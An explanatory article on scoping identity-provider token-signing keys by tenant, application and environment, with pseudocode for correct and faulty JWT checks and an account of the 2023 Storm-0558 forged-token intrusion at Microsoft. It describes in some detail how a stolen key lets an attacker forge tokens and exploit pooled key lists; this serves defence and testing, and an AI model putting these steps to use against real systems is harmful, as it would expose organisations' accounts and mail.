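# Separate token-signing keys for tenants, applications and environments: how far they contain a key theft

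## What a token-signing key does and what its theft allows

A token-signing key is the private cryptographic key that an identity provider uses to sign tokens. The identity provider authenticates users or programs and issues tokens, which are signed statements of who is asking for access and to what. Applications and services that grant access based on these tokens are called relying parties, and they don't need to keep their own passwords. An employee logs in once, and the mail server, the payroll system and the file store all accept the resulting tokens.

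The same arrangement concentrates trust in the key, so anyone who copies it can produce tokens that look exactly like real ones. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) compares the result to giving attackers the "keys to the kingdom". It is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, and was still listed as a draft in March 2026 (NIST, 2026). One way to limit the damage is to run several signing keys and make each valid for only part of a platform, so that a stolen key gives access only to that part.

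Take an invented platform that hosts 200 customer organisations and gives each of them an email, a payroll and a storage application. Each organisation's separate space on the platform is a tenant. That makes 200 tenants and 600 applications, and one identity provider handles the logins for all of them. The operator also runs the whole platform twice: once in production, with real data, and once as a test copy where engineers try out changes. Each copy is an environment. (The word also covers broader divisions, such as a commercial cloud and a separate cloud for government customers.)

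### One login, step by step

Suppose an employee of organisation 17 wants to see a payslip. The steps are roughly those Galluzzo and Regenscheid give, with the key lookup added.

1. The employee opens the payroll application, which finds no existing session and redirects the browser to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider authenticates the employee, say with a password and a code from a phone.
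3. The identity provider writes a token about the employee, signs it with the private key and sends it back by way of the browser.
4. The payroll application fetches the identity provider's key set, the published list of public keys, unless it already holds a recent copy.
5. The payroll application checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the token's fields with the values it expects.
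6. The payroll application looks up what this employee may see and grants access.

The password and the phone code are used only in step 2. The payroll application receives neither, and gets all its information about the login from the token.

In OpenID Connect, a login standard built on the authorisation framework OAuth 2.0, that token is a JSON Web Token (JWT). It consists of a header, a set of fields and a signature, each encoded as text and joined by full stops. Anyone who holds the token can decode and read it unless the operator also encrypts it. The decoded token below takes its key label, subject and times from a sample in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), and its issuer and audience from the invented platform. The signature, a long string of characters that would follow the fields, is left out.

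```
{ "alg": "RS256", "kid": "1e9gdk7" }

{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/org17",
  "sub": "248289761001",
  "aud": "org17-payroll",
  "iat": 1311280970,
  "exp": 1311281970
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the named authority from which the token is supposed to come. In OpenID Connect it is a web address.
- `sub` is the subject, the user or program that the token is about. The value must be unique within the issuer.
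- `aud` is the audience, the relying party for which the token is meant. The payroll application must reject a token that lists only the email application here.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The value above is 20:59:30 UTC on 21 July 2011, which is 1,000 seconds after the time of issue, `iat`.
- `kid` is the key ID, a label in the header that tells the relying party which public key in the key set to use.

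*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) makes the `iss`, `sub`, `aud` and `exp` claims optional in the general format, but OpenID Connect requires all four.

A SAML assertion is the counterpart in an older XML-based standard. It is also a signed statement by an issuer about a subject, with an audience and a validity period. The identity provider publishes its public keys in a SAML metadata document.

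### Where the relying party gets the public key

The payroll application needs only the issuer's address in advance. It appends `/.well-known/openid-configuration` to that address and downloads a discovery document, a short file of settings. Its `jwks_uri` setting is the address of the key set. *OpenID Connect Discovery 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) forbids private keys in that set and requires three values to match exactly: the issuer address the application used, the issuer named in the discovery document, and the token's `iss` field. Without this requirement, an attacker could publish a discovery document that names someone else's issuer but points to the attacker's own keys.

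A single host can serve many issuers, each with its own path, and the specification notes that some multi-tenant platforms need this. Separate issuer names do not guarantee separate keys, however. The invented platform could have 200 issuers, from `org1` to `org200`, each with its own key set, or all 200 discovery documents could point to the same key set.

Applications store the key set and reuse it across logins. Microsoft advises applications that use its identity platform to check for new keys every 24 hours, and to refresh immediately if a token fails against the stored keys, but no more than once every five minutes. Between refreshes, the application checks tokens on its own. This makes the system fast and scalable, but it also means the application can accept a forged token without the identity provider receiving a query about it.

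### Why a public key can check a signature but not make one

RS256, the method named in the sample header, is an RSA signature over a SHA-256 hash. The hash condenses the header and fields into one number, *h*, and any change to the token gives a different *h*. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*. The private key adds a third, *d*. To sign, the identity provider computes

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

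that is, the remainder when *n* divides *h*^*d*. To check, the relying party computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and sees whether the result equals the *h* it worked out from the token. Whoever generates the keys picks the numbers so that the second operation undoes the first.

A toy version has *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. A token that hashes to 4 gets the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4. Now suppose a forger knows only 33 and 3, and wants to sign a token that hashes to 5. The forger needs a number whose cube leaves 5 when divided by 33. With numbers this small, trial and error soon turns up 14. A typical real *n* has 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits, and trial and error is hopeless. Working out *d* is easy for someone who has the two prime factors of *n*, so the scheme rests on the difficulty of finding them. (Real signatures also pad the hash before the calculation,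 which the toy version leaves out.)

An identity provider can therefore publish its public keys, and an attacker who breaks into the payroll application finds no signing key there. Some systems instead sign tokens with a symmetric key, a single secret that both makes and checks the signature, so any relying party that can check a token can also forge one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against symmetric signing, but they acknowledge that, done properly, it has the advantage of requiring a different secret for each pair of identity provider and relying party, so the loss of one secret affects only that pair.

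### What the holder of the private key can write

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed these exact fields. The relying party infers that a user logged in by assuming that only the identity provider has the key. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they write that a token cannot be the basis for a trust decision unless its contents are cryptographically secured, and that the signing key will typically need to be verifiably under the issuer's control. If the key is stolen, the assumption is false, but the relying party cannot tell this from the token.

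So the thief skips steps 1 to 3. Using ordinary software, the thief puts the finance director's identifier in `sub`, the payroll application in `aud` and an expiry date of their choice in `exp`, then signs the token. If the application reads roles or group memberships from the token, the thief adds "administrator". The thief can also fake evidence of a second factor. OpenID Connect's optional `amr` field lists the methods by which the user authenticated, and a forger can list a password and a one-time code there without having either.

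In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, attackers obtained signing certificates from Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft identity-provider software that companies run on their own servers. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe how the attackers then forged SAML assertions, bypassed multifactor authentication and targeted high-value email.

Besides the key, a thief needs a way to present the forged token, which must contain a subject and an audience that the application recognises. Old tokens and log files often reveal both. In one common form of OpenID Connect login, the authorization code flow, the relying party collects the identity token directly from the identity provider over an encrypted connection, so a thief has no obvious way to insert a forged one. Sakimura and colleagues even allow the relying party to rely on that connection instead of checking the signature.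 Forgery works where the caller hands over the token, as with SAML assertions that arrive through a browser and access tokens that programs attach to their requests. An application can make forged tokens harder to use by demanding a registered device, or proof that the caller holds a second key bound to that device. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend such measures, and advise against granting access solely because a token is valid.

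### A stolen token and a stolen key

Thieves also steal finished tokens, for instance from a browser or a log. This is a much smaller loss than a stolen key, because the thief gets only one user's session. The thief can replay the token but cannot change anything in it, including the user, audience and expiry time, without invalidating the signature. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that identity and access tokens last no more than an hour. The thief's access can last longer than that, because an application may keep a session open after the token that started it has expired. A stolen refresh token, which a program exchanges for new tokens when the old ones expire, also extends the access.

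Someone who steals a signing key can forge tokens for any session that the key is trusted to authenticate, now or in the future, even for users who have not logged in for months. Short token lifetimes are little help, since the thief can sign a new token whenever the last one expires. Unique token identifiers, which relying parties use to detect replays, are also little help because the thief can put a new identifier in each token.

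A key theft is also harder to recover from than a token theft. After a token theft, the operator ends the session or waits for the token to expire. After a key theft, the operator has to withdraw the public key from the key set, which makes every token signed with that key fail, including the legitimate ones. Switching to a new key may not be enough. Auth0's *Signing Keys*, the documentation of a commercial identity platform, notes that tokens signed with the previous key still work after rotation, and that revoking the old key is a separate step. Stored copies of the key set can delay recovery further, since an application that refreshes its copy once a day could go on accepting a withdrawn key for most of a day. The rule about refreshing after a failure would not help, because the forged token passes against the stored key.

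### What one key opens

The blast radius of a theft is everything the thief can open with what they took. For a signing key, that depends on which relying parties accept its signatures. A shared key is one whose tokens work across several tenants, applications or environments. The alternative is to divide the platform into partitions, where each partition is a set of tenants, applications or environments with its own signing key, valid nowhere else. On the invented platform, the production figures look like this:

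| Stolen key | Whom the thief can impersonate, and where | Applications opened |
|---|---|---|
| One key shared by the whole platform | Any user of any organisation, in all its applications | 600 |
| Organisation 17's key | Any user of organisation 17, in email, payroll and storage | 3 |
| The key for organisation 17's payroll application | Any user of organisation 17, in payroll only | 1 |

The second row is close to how Auth0 works. Each Auth0 tenant has its own private key, which signs the tenant's identity tokens, access tokens and SAML assertions. An operator could instead divide keys by application, with one payroll key for all 200 organisations. Someone who stole that key could get into all 200 payroll applications but not into anyone's email.

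If the test and production environments share a signing key, a thief who breaks into the test environment can also forge logins to the production applications. Operators do not always guard the two environments equally well. Giving each environment its own key limits the same break-in to forged logins to test data.

The counts are only a rough measure of harm. One organisation's storage may hold more valuable data than fifty payroll systems. Access to email also often lets a thief reset passwords for other applications and enter them without the stolen key.

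The two lower rows also depend on organisation 18's applications refusing tokens signed with organisation 17's key, which the key itself cannot guarantee. If they accept such tokens, the platform has a shared key in practice. This happened in the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, where attackers used a stolen key meant only for the commercial environment to open government mailboxes as well.

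## How applications must check tokens for separate keys to work

RSA verification does not check which tenant, application or environment a key belongs to, so a token for organisation 18 signed with organisation 17's key will verify against organisation 17's public key. The relying party's code must therefore restrict which public keys it uses for which tokens. A key is confined to its partition only if every relying party outside that partition refuses it.

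### A correct check

On the invented platform, organisation 17's payroll application could check an identity token like this:

```
trusted = { "https://login.example.com/org17": organisation 17's key set }

check(token):
    if token.iss is not in trusted:               reject
    keys = trusted[token.iss]          # this issuer's keys and no others
    key  = the key in keys labelled token.kid
    if there is no such key:                      reject
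    if the RS256 signature fails with key:        reject
    if token.aud is not "org17-payroll":          reject
    if token.type is not "identity token":        reject
    if token.exp has passed:                      reject
    accept
```

The application can safely read `iss` before verifying the token because it uses the value only to pick an entry from its own list. A made-up issuer is not on the list, and a real one leads to a public key whose matching private key the forger does not have. If the signature is valid, it also confirms the issuer.

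The list has to come from the application's configuration. If the application instead downloaded the discovery document from the address in `iss` and used whatever keys it found, it would accept a token from anyone with a web server, and a forger would not need to steal a key.

The forger also writes the header, so the application should take as little from it as possible. It may use the `kid` label to choose among the issuer's keys, but must not use it to add one. The JWT format lets a header carry a public key, or the address of one, and the application has to ignore both. Code that accepts whatever signature method `alg` names can end up treating the RSA public key as a symmetric secret, and because that key is public, anyone could then forge tokens. This is why the check above fixes RS256 in advance.

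The audience, type and expiry lines limit what someone can do with a genuine token. The type line separates identity tokens, which tell an application who logged in, from access tokens, which let a program call a service. None of these lines stops a thief who has organisation 17's key, because the thief can fill in all three fields correctly.

An application that serves many tenants also has to look up users by issuer and subject together, because a subject identifier is unique only within its issuer. Suppose the operator replaces the 200 payroll applications with a single one for all 200 organisations. Its list then has 200 issuers, each with its own key set, and the check stays the same apart from the new audience value. If the application looked up users by `sub` alone, a thief with organisation 18's key could sign a token with organisation 18's issuer in `iss` and the identifier of organisation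 17's finance director in `sub`. The token would pass every line of the check, and the thief could open the director's payslip.

The same rule applies to SAML. The relying party has to verify an assertion with a certificate from the metadata of the issuer named in the assertion, not with just any certificate it trusts.

### A faulty check that looks almost the same

Now suppose a developer puts the keys of all 200 organisations into one list, perhaps because it is easier to download one file than 200:

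```
all_keys = the key sets of org1, org2, ... org200 in one list

check(token):
    if token.iss is not in trusted:               reject
    key = the key in all_keys labelled token.kid
    if there is no such key:                      reject
    (signature, audience, type and expiry as before)
    accept
```

The only difference is where the key comes from. This version still compares the issuer with the list of trusted issuers, and a reviewer could easily assume that this check is enough.

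A thief who has stolen organisation 18's key can create a token with organisation 17's address in `iss`, the finance director in `sub`, `org17-payroll` in `aud`, and the label of organisation 18's key in `kid`. The issuer is on the list, so the first line passes. The pooled list contains a key with that label, and the signature matches it because the thief signed with the private half. The remaining fields hold what the application expects, so it lets the thief in.

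With the correct check, the application looks for the label in organisation 17's key set, does not find it and rejects the token. If the thief writes the label of organisation 17's key instead, the application finds that key, but the signature fails verification with it.

| Forged token | Pooled keys, no issuer comparison | Pooled keys, issuer text compared | Only the issuer's own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
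| Organisation 18's key, `iss` names organisation 18 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Organisation 18's key, `iss` names organisation 17 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Organisation 17's key, `iss` names organisation 17 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

A thief who has a signing key can put any issuer in `iss` before signing the token, and the signature only protects that text from later changes. Comparing the text of `iss` therefore stops a forged token only if the thief names the issuer that the stolen key belongs to.

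With pooled keys, separate keys are worse than one shared key. Each of the 200 keys now opens all 600 applications, so there are 200 chances to steal a key to everything. If each key had a 0.1% chance of theft in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A single shared key would carry a 0.1% chance of the same loss. (Thefts are rarely independent, since operators tend to keep their keys in one place, so 18% is too high for most real platforms.)

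A developer can keep the pooled list and still tie keys to issuers. Each entry in the list then needs a field that names the issuer to which the key belongs, and the check needs one more line after it finds the key:

```
    if key.issuer is not token.iss:               reject
```

Every legitimate token passes with or without this line, so neither ordinary use nor a test suite made up only of valid logins will show that it is missing.

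### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft then called Storm-0558 and now calls Antique Typhoon exploited a pooled key list to read the email of US government officials. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and industry experts with Microsoft's cooperation. The Board links the group to the Chinese government.

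Microsoft ran two identity systems. One served consumers with personal accounts, such as Outlook.com users. The other, Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID), served companies and government agencies. Each had its own signing keys, which Microsoft managed separately, so in principle consumer and enterprise accounts formed two partitions.

The stolen key belonged to Microsoft's consumer system. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this because of difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. That year, it also stopped rotating consumer keys altogether after an outage. According to the cloud security company Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key*, the certificate published with the key expired on 4 April 2021, but the public key stayed on Microsoft's lists until some time between 27 June and 5 July 2023. An application needs only the numbers *n*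 and *e* to check a signature, and if it reads nothing else from the list, it will not detect that the certificate has expired.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a consumer key gave access to enterprise mail. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys at a common address because customers wanted to build applications that accepted both kinds of account. It updated its documentation to explain which keys were valid for which accounts, but did not add a check for this to the library it supplied for checking signatures. In 2022, the developers of Microsoft's mail system started using the common address. They assumed that the library did all the necessary checks, so they did not add the missing one. The mail system then accepted tokens for enterprise mailboxes that were signed with a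 consumer key.

If Microsoft's dates are right, a change in one relying party let an attacker use a six-year-old consumer key to access enterprise accounts on Exchange Online, the company's hosted mail service, without any change to the key itself.

Microsoft stresses the mail developers' wrong assumption, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board stresses that Microsoft had not adequately updated the development kits that its own teams and its partners used. The Board's emphasis seems more useful for preventing a repeat. Developers will keep assuming that a token with a valid signature is valid, and fixing a library is easier than correcting every developer who uses it.

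Microsoft (2023) reported that the group used the key to forge a token, which it presented to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of the mail service. The group then obtained a second token, for Exchange Online, through an interface that Outlook Web Access uses for this purpose. A separate design flaw let the group get new tokens from that interface by presenting old ones. The group's scripts then downloaded messages, attachments and folder information. Microsoft told the Board that the group might have discovered by trial and error that consumer keys worked on enterprise mail.

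The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of which were in the United States. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets by weighing what it could collect against the risk of detection.

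The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 and 16 June. Its security team had written an alert rule for a mailbox-access log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected that the group was replaying stolen tokens. When its analysts found that the access matched no tokens in the identity system's logs, they considered whether the group had stolen an enterprise key. By 26 June they had established that the signatures came from a consumer key.

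After that, the wrong key made the group easy to track. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with consumer keys, so every request with that combination came from the intruders. Checking that the key matched the issuer would have blocked these requests. Even just logging a warning about the mismatch could have exposed the group at its first forged enterprise login, without a customer's help.

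Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the key in Outlook Web Access on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and on 3 July blocked its use for all affected consumer customers. The Board's timeline lists 24 June as the date Microsoft invalidated the key, which seems inconsistent with the Board's own finding that Microsoft identified the key two days later.

Microsoft did not establish how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said the most probable source was a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory at the time of a failure. Microsoft believed that a crash dump from April 2021 had contained the key and had ended up on the corporate network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account it had taken over. In March 2024 Microsoft added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the signing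 environment through operational errors and that the group had found it through the engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the theft took place. The Board also considers it unresolved whether the group obtained other keys.

### What a correct check would have changed

If the mail system had compared the key with the issuer, Outlook Web Access would have rejected the first forged enterprise token. The group could not have used that token to obtain others, so the renewal flaw would not have helped it reach enterprise mail. The Cyber Safety Review Board likewise concludes that without the validation error the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer. With this key, the group would have reached none of the 22 organisations and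 taken none of the 60,000 State Department emails. It might still have got some of the same mail by phishing, which it turned to almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the key.

Even a correct check would not have protected the 503 personal accounts, because the key was valid for consumer mail and forged tokens for those accounts would have passed. That exposure alone was serious, since some were Hotmail accounts of current and former employees of an affected government organisation. The group might also have gone after more personal accounts if it had been unable to reach enterprise mail.

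The correct check would have confined the theft to the consumer partition, which contained every consumer on the platform. Wiz counted eight public keys on the list for personal-account applications, and an application accepted a signature matching any of them for any consumer. Listing several keys helps an operator replace old keys with new ones, but it does not reduce the number of accounts exposed when one key is stolen.

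One remedy is to make the partitions smaller, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends tying keys to individual customers. Microsoft has since made "fine-grained key partitioning" an objective of its Secure Future Initiative, the security programme it announced in November 2023. In a summary of its November 2025 progress report, Microsoft says partitioning is in place for many key types but does not say how large the partitions are.

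The Board also recommends what it calls stateful tokens, so that services do not rely on the signature alone. The identity provider records every token it issues in a database, and the service looks up each incoming token there before granting access. A forged token has no entry, so it fails even if it is signed with the right key. This would have protected consumer mail as well. Google rebuilt its identity system around such tokens as far as it could, after intrusions in 2009 that investigators have also linked to Storm-0558. However, looking up every token is slower than checking only its signature, and the Board notes that third-party services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system cannot use this method.

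### How many applications the key could open

Microsoft's first disclosure, on 11 July 2023, covered Outlook.com and Exchange Online. Ten days later, Wiz argued that the stolen key could have given attackers access to many other applications. Its researchers searched archived copies of Microsoft's key lists for a key that disappeared around the time Microsoft replaced the stolen one. They found one whose certificate thumbprint, a short hash that identifies the certificate, matched the thumbprint Microsoft had published. They then worked out which kinds of application relied on lists containing that key.

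| Accounts that the application accepts | What the thief could do, according to Wiz |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Impersonate any user |
| Personal and organisational accounts | Impersonate any user with a personal account, and organisational users too if the application did not compare the key's issuer with `iss` |
| Accounts from any organisation, but no personal accounts | Get in only if the application used the common key list instead of the one for organisations |
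| Accounts from one organisation only | Nothing |

The first group includes Microsoft services such as OneDrive and Teams, where they accept personal accounts, and other companies' applications with a "login with Microsoft" button. The table covers only version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol, because version 1.0 applications did not use the key.

The second group depends on the extra line from the pooled check. Microsoft's list gives an issuer for each key, and the stolen key's issuer was the consumer tenant's address. Microsoft's guidelines advise developers to compare that field with the token's `iss`. But Wiz points out that this comparison is Microsoft's own extension to OpenID Connect, and each application's owner has to implement it. A developer who follows the general standard, or uses a library written for it, may never learn that the field exists. Wiz feared that many applications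 lacked the comparison and wrote of "millions" that were potentially vulnerable, but it gave no count of those that actually accepted the wrong key.

Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was confident, from extensive log analysis and from tracking the group directly, that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online. In its March 2024 update, Microsoft reported that its continuing investigations had found no additional impact on customers. The Board reported Microsoft's confidence but agreed with Wiz that the group could have used the key against other Microsoft and third-party applications. Some of these trusted the key by design because they accepted consumer accounts, and others would have trusted it because their code failed to check tokens properly.

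These positions are compatible, since Wiz was describing what the key could open and Microsoft what the group did open. Wiz's wider estimate is the right one for judging how well the partition worked, because the blast radius of a theft includes everything the key could open. Microsoft has good evidence of how the key was used on its own services, where it has the logs, but weaker evidence for other companies' applications. A thief can forge tokens on a private computer without leaving any trace at the identity provider, and according to Wiz most application owners do not keep logs detailed enough to show which key signed a token. Before Microsoft revoked the key, an intruder could also have used a forged login to create separate access keys for an application, and those would have kept working after the revocation.

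### Repairs and the move to standard libraries

Microsoft added the missing comparison to its libraries, used the updated versions to fix the mail system, and clarified its documentation. Wiz dates the change in the official Azure development kit to 12 July 2023. Applications that install the new version get the comparison automatically, so their developers no longer have to know about it.

This does not help an application that uses its own validation code or an outdated library. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft used different client libraries across its systems, which made it hard to check tokens uniformly and complicated the repair. The Board recommended that all of a cloud provider's services use the same authentication libraries.

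Microsoft has adopted this as an objective and publishes the share of Entra ID tokens for its own applications that its standard libraries check. The share was more than 73% in the first progress report, in September 2024, according to TechTarget. Microsoft reported 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. *Securing our future* (2026), which announces Microsoft's July 2026 report, does not update the share. Its figure of 98.7% for "cross-boundary credential isolation" refers to removing secrets that an intruder could use to move between tenants or clouds, not to how applications check tokens.

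A rise from 73% to 94% in a little over a year is substantial for a company with so much old code. But the figure covers only Microsoft's own applications, not the customers' applications that made up much of Wiz's concern. It also counts tokens rather than applications, so the remaining 6% or so could belong to one busy service or to hundreds of obscure ones, and an intruder can pick whichever has the weakest check. In 2023, one mail system with a faulty check exposed enterprise mailboxes around the world. A list of the applications that still check tokens with other code, and the data each one holds, would be a better guide to the remaining risk.

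On balance, the Board's advice to put every application on the same library seems right, because Microsoft's engineers can test one piece of code far more thoroughly than dozens and can repair a mistake in one place. The drawback is that a mistake in the library affects every application. The mail system's developers relied on Microsoft's own library, and the comparison was missing there too. The benefit also depends on the library doing the whole check by default. It should refuse every token until the developer has specified the issuer and the audience.

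An operator can also test the applications directly. In the invented platform's test environment, engineers could write organisation 17's issuer and audience into a token, sign it with organisation 18's test key, and send it to organisation 17's payroll application. Any answer except a refusal means the two organisations share a key in practice. One such token for each of the 600 applications would catch a pooled list like the one above, provided the test copies run the same code and settings as production. The engineers would need to repeat the test whenever an application changes its library or the address where it fetches keys, because a change of address exposed Microsoft's enterprise mail in 2022.

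## Separate keys for each tenant and each environment

An operator can divide its signing keys by tenant, by environment or by both. In each case, every partition gets its own issuer address, discovery document, key set and private key, and the applications inside it trust only that issuer.

### How an operator sets up a partition

When organisation 18 joins the invented platform, the operator takes these steps:

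1. Generate a new key pair from fresh random numbers, so that nobody can work out the private key from another tenant's.
2. Store the private key so that the identity provider uses it only for organisation 18's logins.
3. Publish the public key in a key set that contains no other tenant's keys.
4. Publish a discovery document that names organisation 18's issuer and the address of this key set.
5. Enter the issuer address in the settings of organisation 18's email, payroll and storage applications.

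The relevant lines of two tenants' discovery documents would then look like this:

```
{ "issuer":   "https://login.example.com/org17",
  "jwks_uri": "https://login.example.com/org17/keys" }

{ "issuer":   "https://login.example.com/org18",
  "jwks_uri": "https://login.example.com/org18/keys" }
```

When someone logs in at an address under `/org18`, the identity provider reads the tenant from the address, writes organisation 18's issuer into the token's `iss` claim and signs the token with organisation 18's private key. All 200 tenants can still use the same servers, software and login page.

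For a test environment, the operator repeats the steps with a different address, such as `https://login.test.example.com/org18`. With a separate key for each tenant in each environment, the platform has 400 keys, each of which gives access to three applications in one environment.

### Separate issuer names over one shared key

An operator can also carry out steps 4 and 5 without step 1. The platform then has 200 issuer names and 200 discovery documents, but the same key signs everything. The table compares the possible arrangements. It assumes that every application does the correct check from the previous section, and that all payroll applications use the audience `payroll`, so the audience does not distinguish one tenant from another.

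| Arrangement | Genuine token for organisation 18, presented to organisation 17's payroll application | Forged token for organisation 17, signed with the key that organisation 18 uses |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer, one key | Passes | Passes |
| 200 issuers, one key | Fails | Passes |
| 200 issuers, 200 keys | Fails | Fails |

Separate names are therefore useful against someone who has stolen a finished token. After a key theft, 200 names over one key contain nothing.

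An outsider can easily mistake a shared key for separate ones, because two tenants' key-set addresses can return the same key, even under different `kid` labels. Comparing the numbers *n* and *e* is more reliable than comparing labels. If the same pair appears in both key sets, the tenants share a key.

Some common evidence for auditors also fails to prove that tenants have separate keys. Abuhakmeh, in *Token Issuer Isolation*, suggests showing auditors the distinct key IDs in each tenant's key set, together with monthly automated tests in which one tenant's applications reject tokens from another tenant's issuer. A platform with 200 issuer names and one key could pass both checks, because the same key might be listed under different IDs and the applications would reject the foreign tokens for their issuer name, whichever key signed them. The test described in the previous section does check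 the key, because it uses a token that names organisation 17 but is signed with organisation 18's key.

### What three identity products provide

At Auth0, each tenant has its own key. The certificate on each application's settings page belongs to the tenant, so it does not mean that the application has its own key. According to Auth0, a tenant also has a previous key and a next key in the queue. These make replacement smoother but do not separate the tenant's applications from one another.

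The same design gives customers a form of environment separation. Auth0 advises them to try key rotation on a development tenant before doing it in production. Like any other tenant, a development tenant has its own key, so a thief who steals that key cannot sign tokens for production.

Companies use Duende IdentityServer to build and run their own identity providers. Version 8 lets one installation serve many issuers. According to Abuhakmeh, who writes for the vendor, each issuer has its own discovery document, key set, private key and rotation schedule, and the software manages all of these automatically. One tenant could replace its key monthly and another quarterly, and an emergency replacement for one would not affect the others.

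The operator chooses where to keep Duende's keys. Abuhakmeh lists separate key vaults, separate partitions of a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that holds keys) and separate database records. These options differ greatly in protection, since someone who copies a database table gets every record in it. Abuhakmeh acknowledges that separate issuers do not protect against a break-in to the infrastructure they run on.

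Abuhakmeh also calls cross-tenant replay "mathematically impossible", which is too strong. The mathematics guarantees only that a signature made with one key will not verify with an unrelated one. His argument assumes that applications fetch keys only from their own tenant's issuer, but an application with a pooled key list also accepts keys from other issuers.

Microsoft Entra ID probably shares its standard keys among tenants. Wiz's analysis of the 2023 theft described one key list for applications that accept accounts from any organisation. Such an application could hardly download a separate key for every organisation that Microsoft serves. This evidence is indirect, and Microsoft's later work on key partitioning may have changed the arrangement. A customer with two Entra tenants can check whether they share a key by downloading both key sets and comparing them, but finding no common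 key would not show how Microsoft treats other tenants.

The choice of product therefore determines much of the damage a stolen signing key can do, before the customer configures anything. Buyers of an identity service should ask which tenants each signing key is valid for, because a platform can give every tenant its own issuer and still use the same key to sign tokens for all of them.

### How separate tenant keys change the odds

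Separate keys make the largest losses much less likely, but they do not necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose again that each key has a 0.1% chance of being stolen each year, that thefts are independent, and that every application checks tokens correctly.

With one shared key, the expected number of exposed tenants per year is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. With 200 separate keys, it is also 0.2 (200 × 0.001 × 1). Organisation 17's chance of exposure is 0.1% per year either way.

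| Outcome in one year | One shared key | 200 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tenant exposed | 0.1% | about 18% |
| At least two tenants exposed | 0.1% | about 1.7% |
| At least five tenants exposed | 0.1% | about 0.0002% |
| Average number of tenants exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The operator has exchanged a rare disaster for more frequent small incidents. This is usually better, because the operator can notify one customer, replace one key and watch three applications far more thoroughly than it can deal with 200 customers at once.

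The assumption of equal theft rates also understates the benefit of separate keys. A key to 600 applications attracts more capable thieves than a key to three, and they can justify spending more to steal it. With separate keys, a spy who wants organisation 17's payroll has to target that organisation's key.

This benefits some tenants more than others. Under a shared key, a small charity on the platform is exposed whenever someone comes for the defence contractor next door. A separate key frees the charity from that risk. The contractor was the target all along, and its own key is still worth stealing. It gains mainly from the chance to have that key guarded better than the others. (If one break-in takes all 200 keys, the thefts are not independent and most of this advantage disappears.)

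### Government guidance on how far a key should reach

In the December 2025 draft of US government guidance from NIST, Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that operators must scope signing keys "at the lowest reasonable level", such as a single tenant, a customer or a set of customers. A key generated for one segment must not be usable outside that segment.

The main example is a cloud provider that serves both commercial and government customers. A key that signs tokens for a commercial tenant should not be valid in an instance authorised under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. The two kinds of key may have different protection, and without this rule a thief could steal the less protected key and use it in the government instance.

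"Lowest reasonable" leaves operators a lot of discretion. The invented platform could put its tenants into 20 groups of ten, give each group a key and call each group a set of customers. One theft would then open 30 applications, far fewer than the platform's 600 but ten times the three that belong to a single tenant. The draft does not specify which result is reasonable, but it says that providers and their federal customers need to determine and document the scope of keys, so a customer can at least ask for the document and see how many others share its key.

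NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final version on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026). Nearly 250 public comments shaped the text, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Okta and Amazon Web Services were among the contributing companies. NIST had specifically asked for comments on the difficulties of key scoping, so the large providers had a chance to argue against it.

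The requirement remained after the draft. According to Mascellino's summary, operators must scope keys to the narrowest sensible boundary, and a key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment must not sign tokens inside one. The draft gave this as an example, and it is now a separate rule.

Another change weakens the incentive to give each tenant its own key. The draft let an operator keep a single-tenant key in use for longer than one shared among tenants. The final limits depend instead on how sensitive the system is.

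A partition needs both a rule about which keys may sign and applications that reject tokens signed with the wrong key. Microsoft had such a rule in 2023, but its mail system still accepted the forged tokens. The draft addresses this by requiring that a key be unusable outside its segment and that applications confirm the source of every token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that the final guidance also covers proper verification before access.

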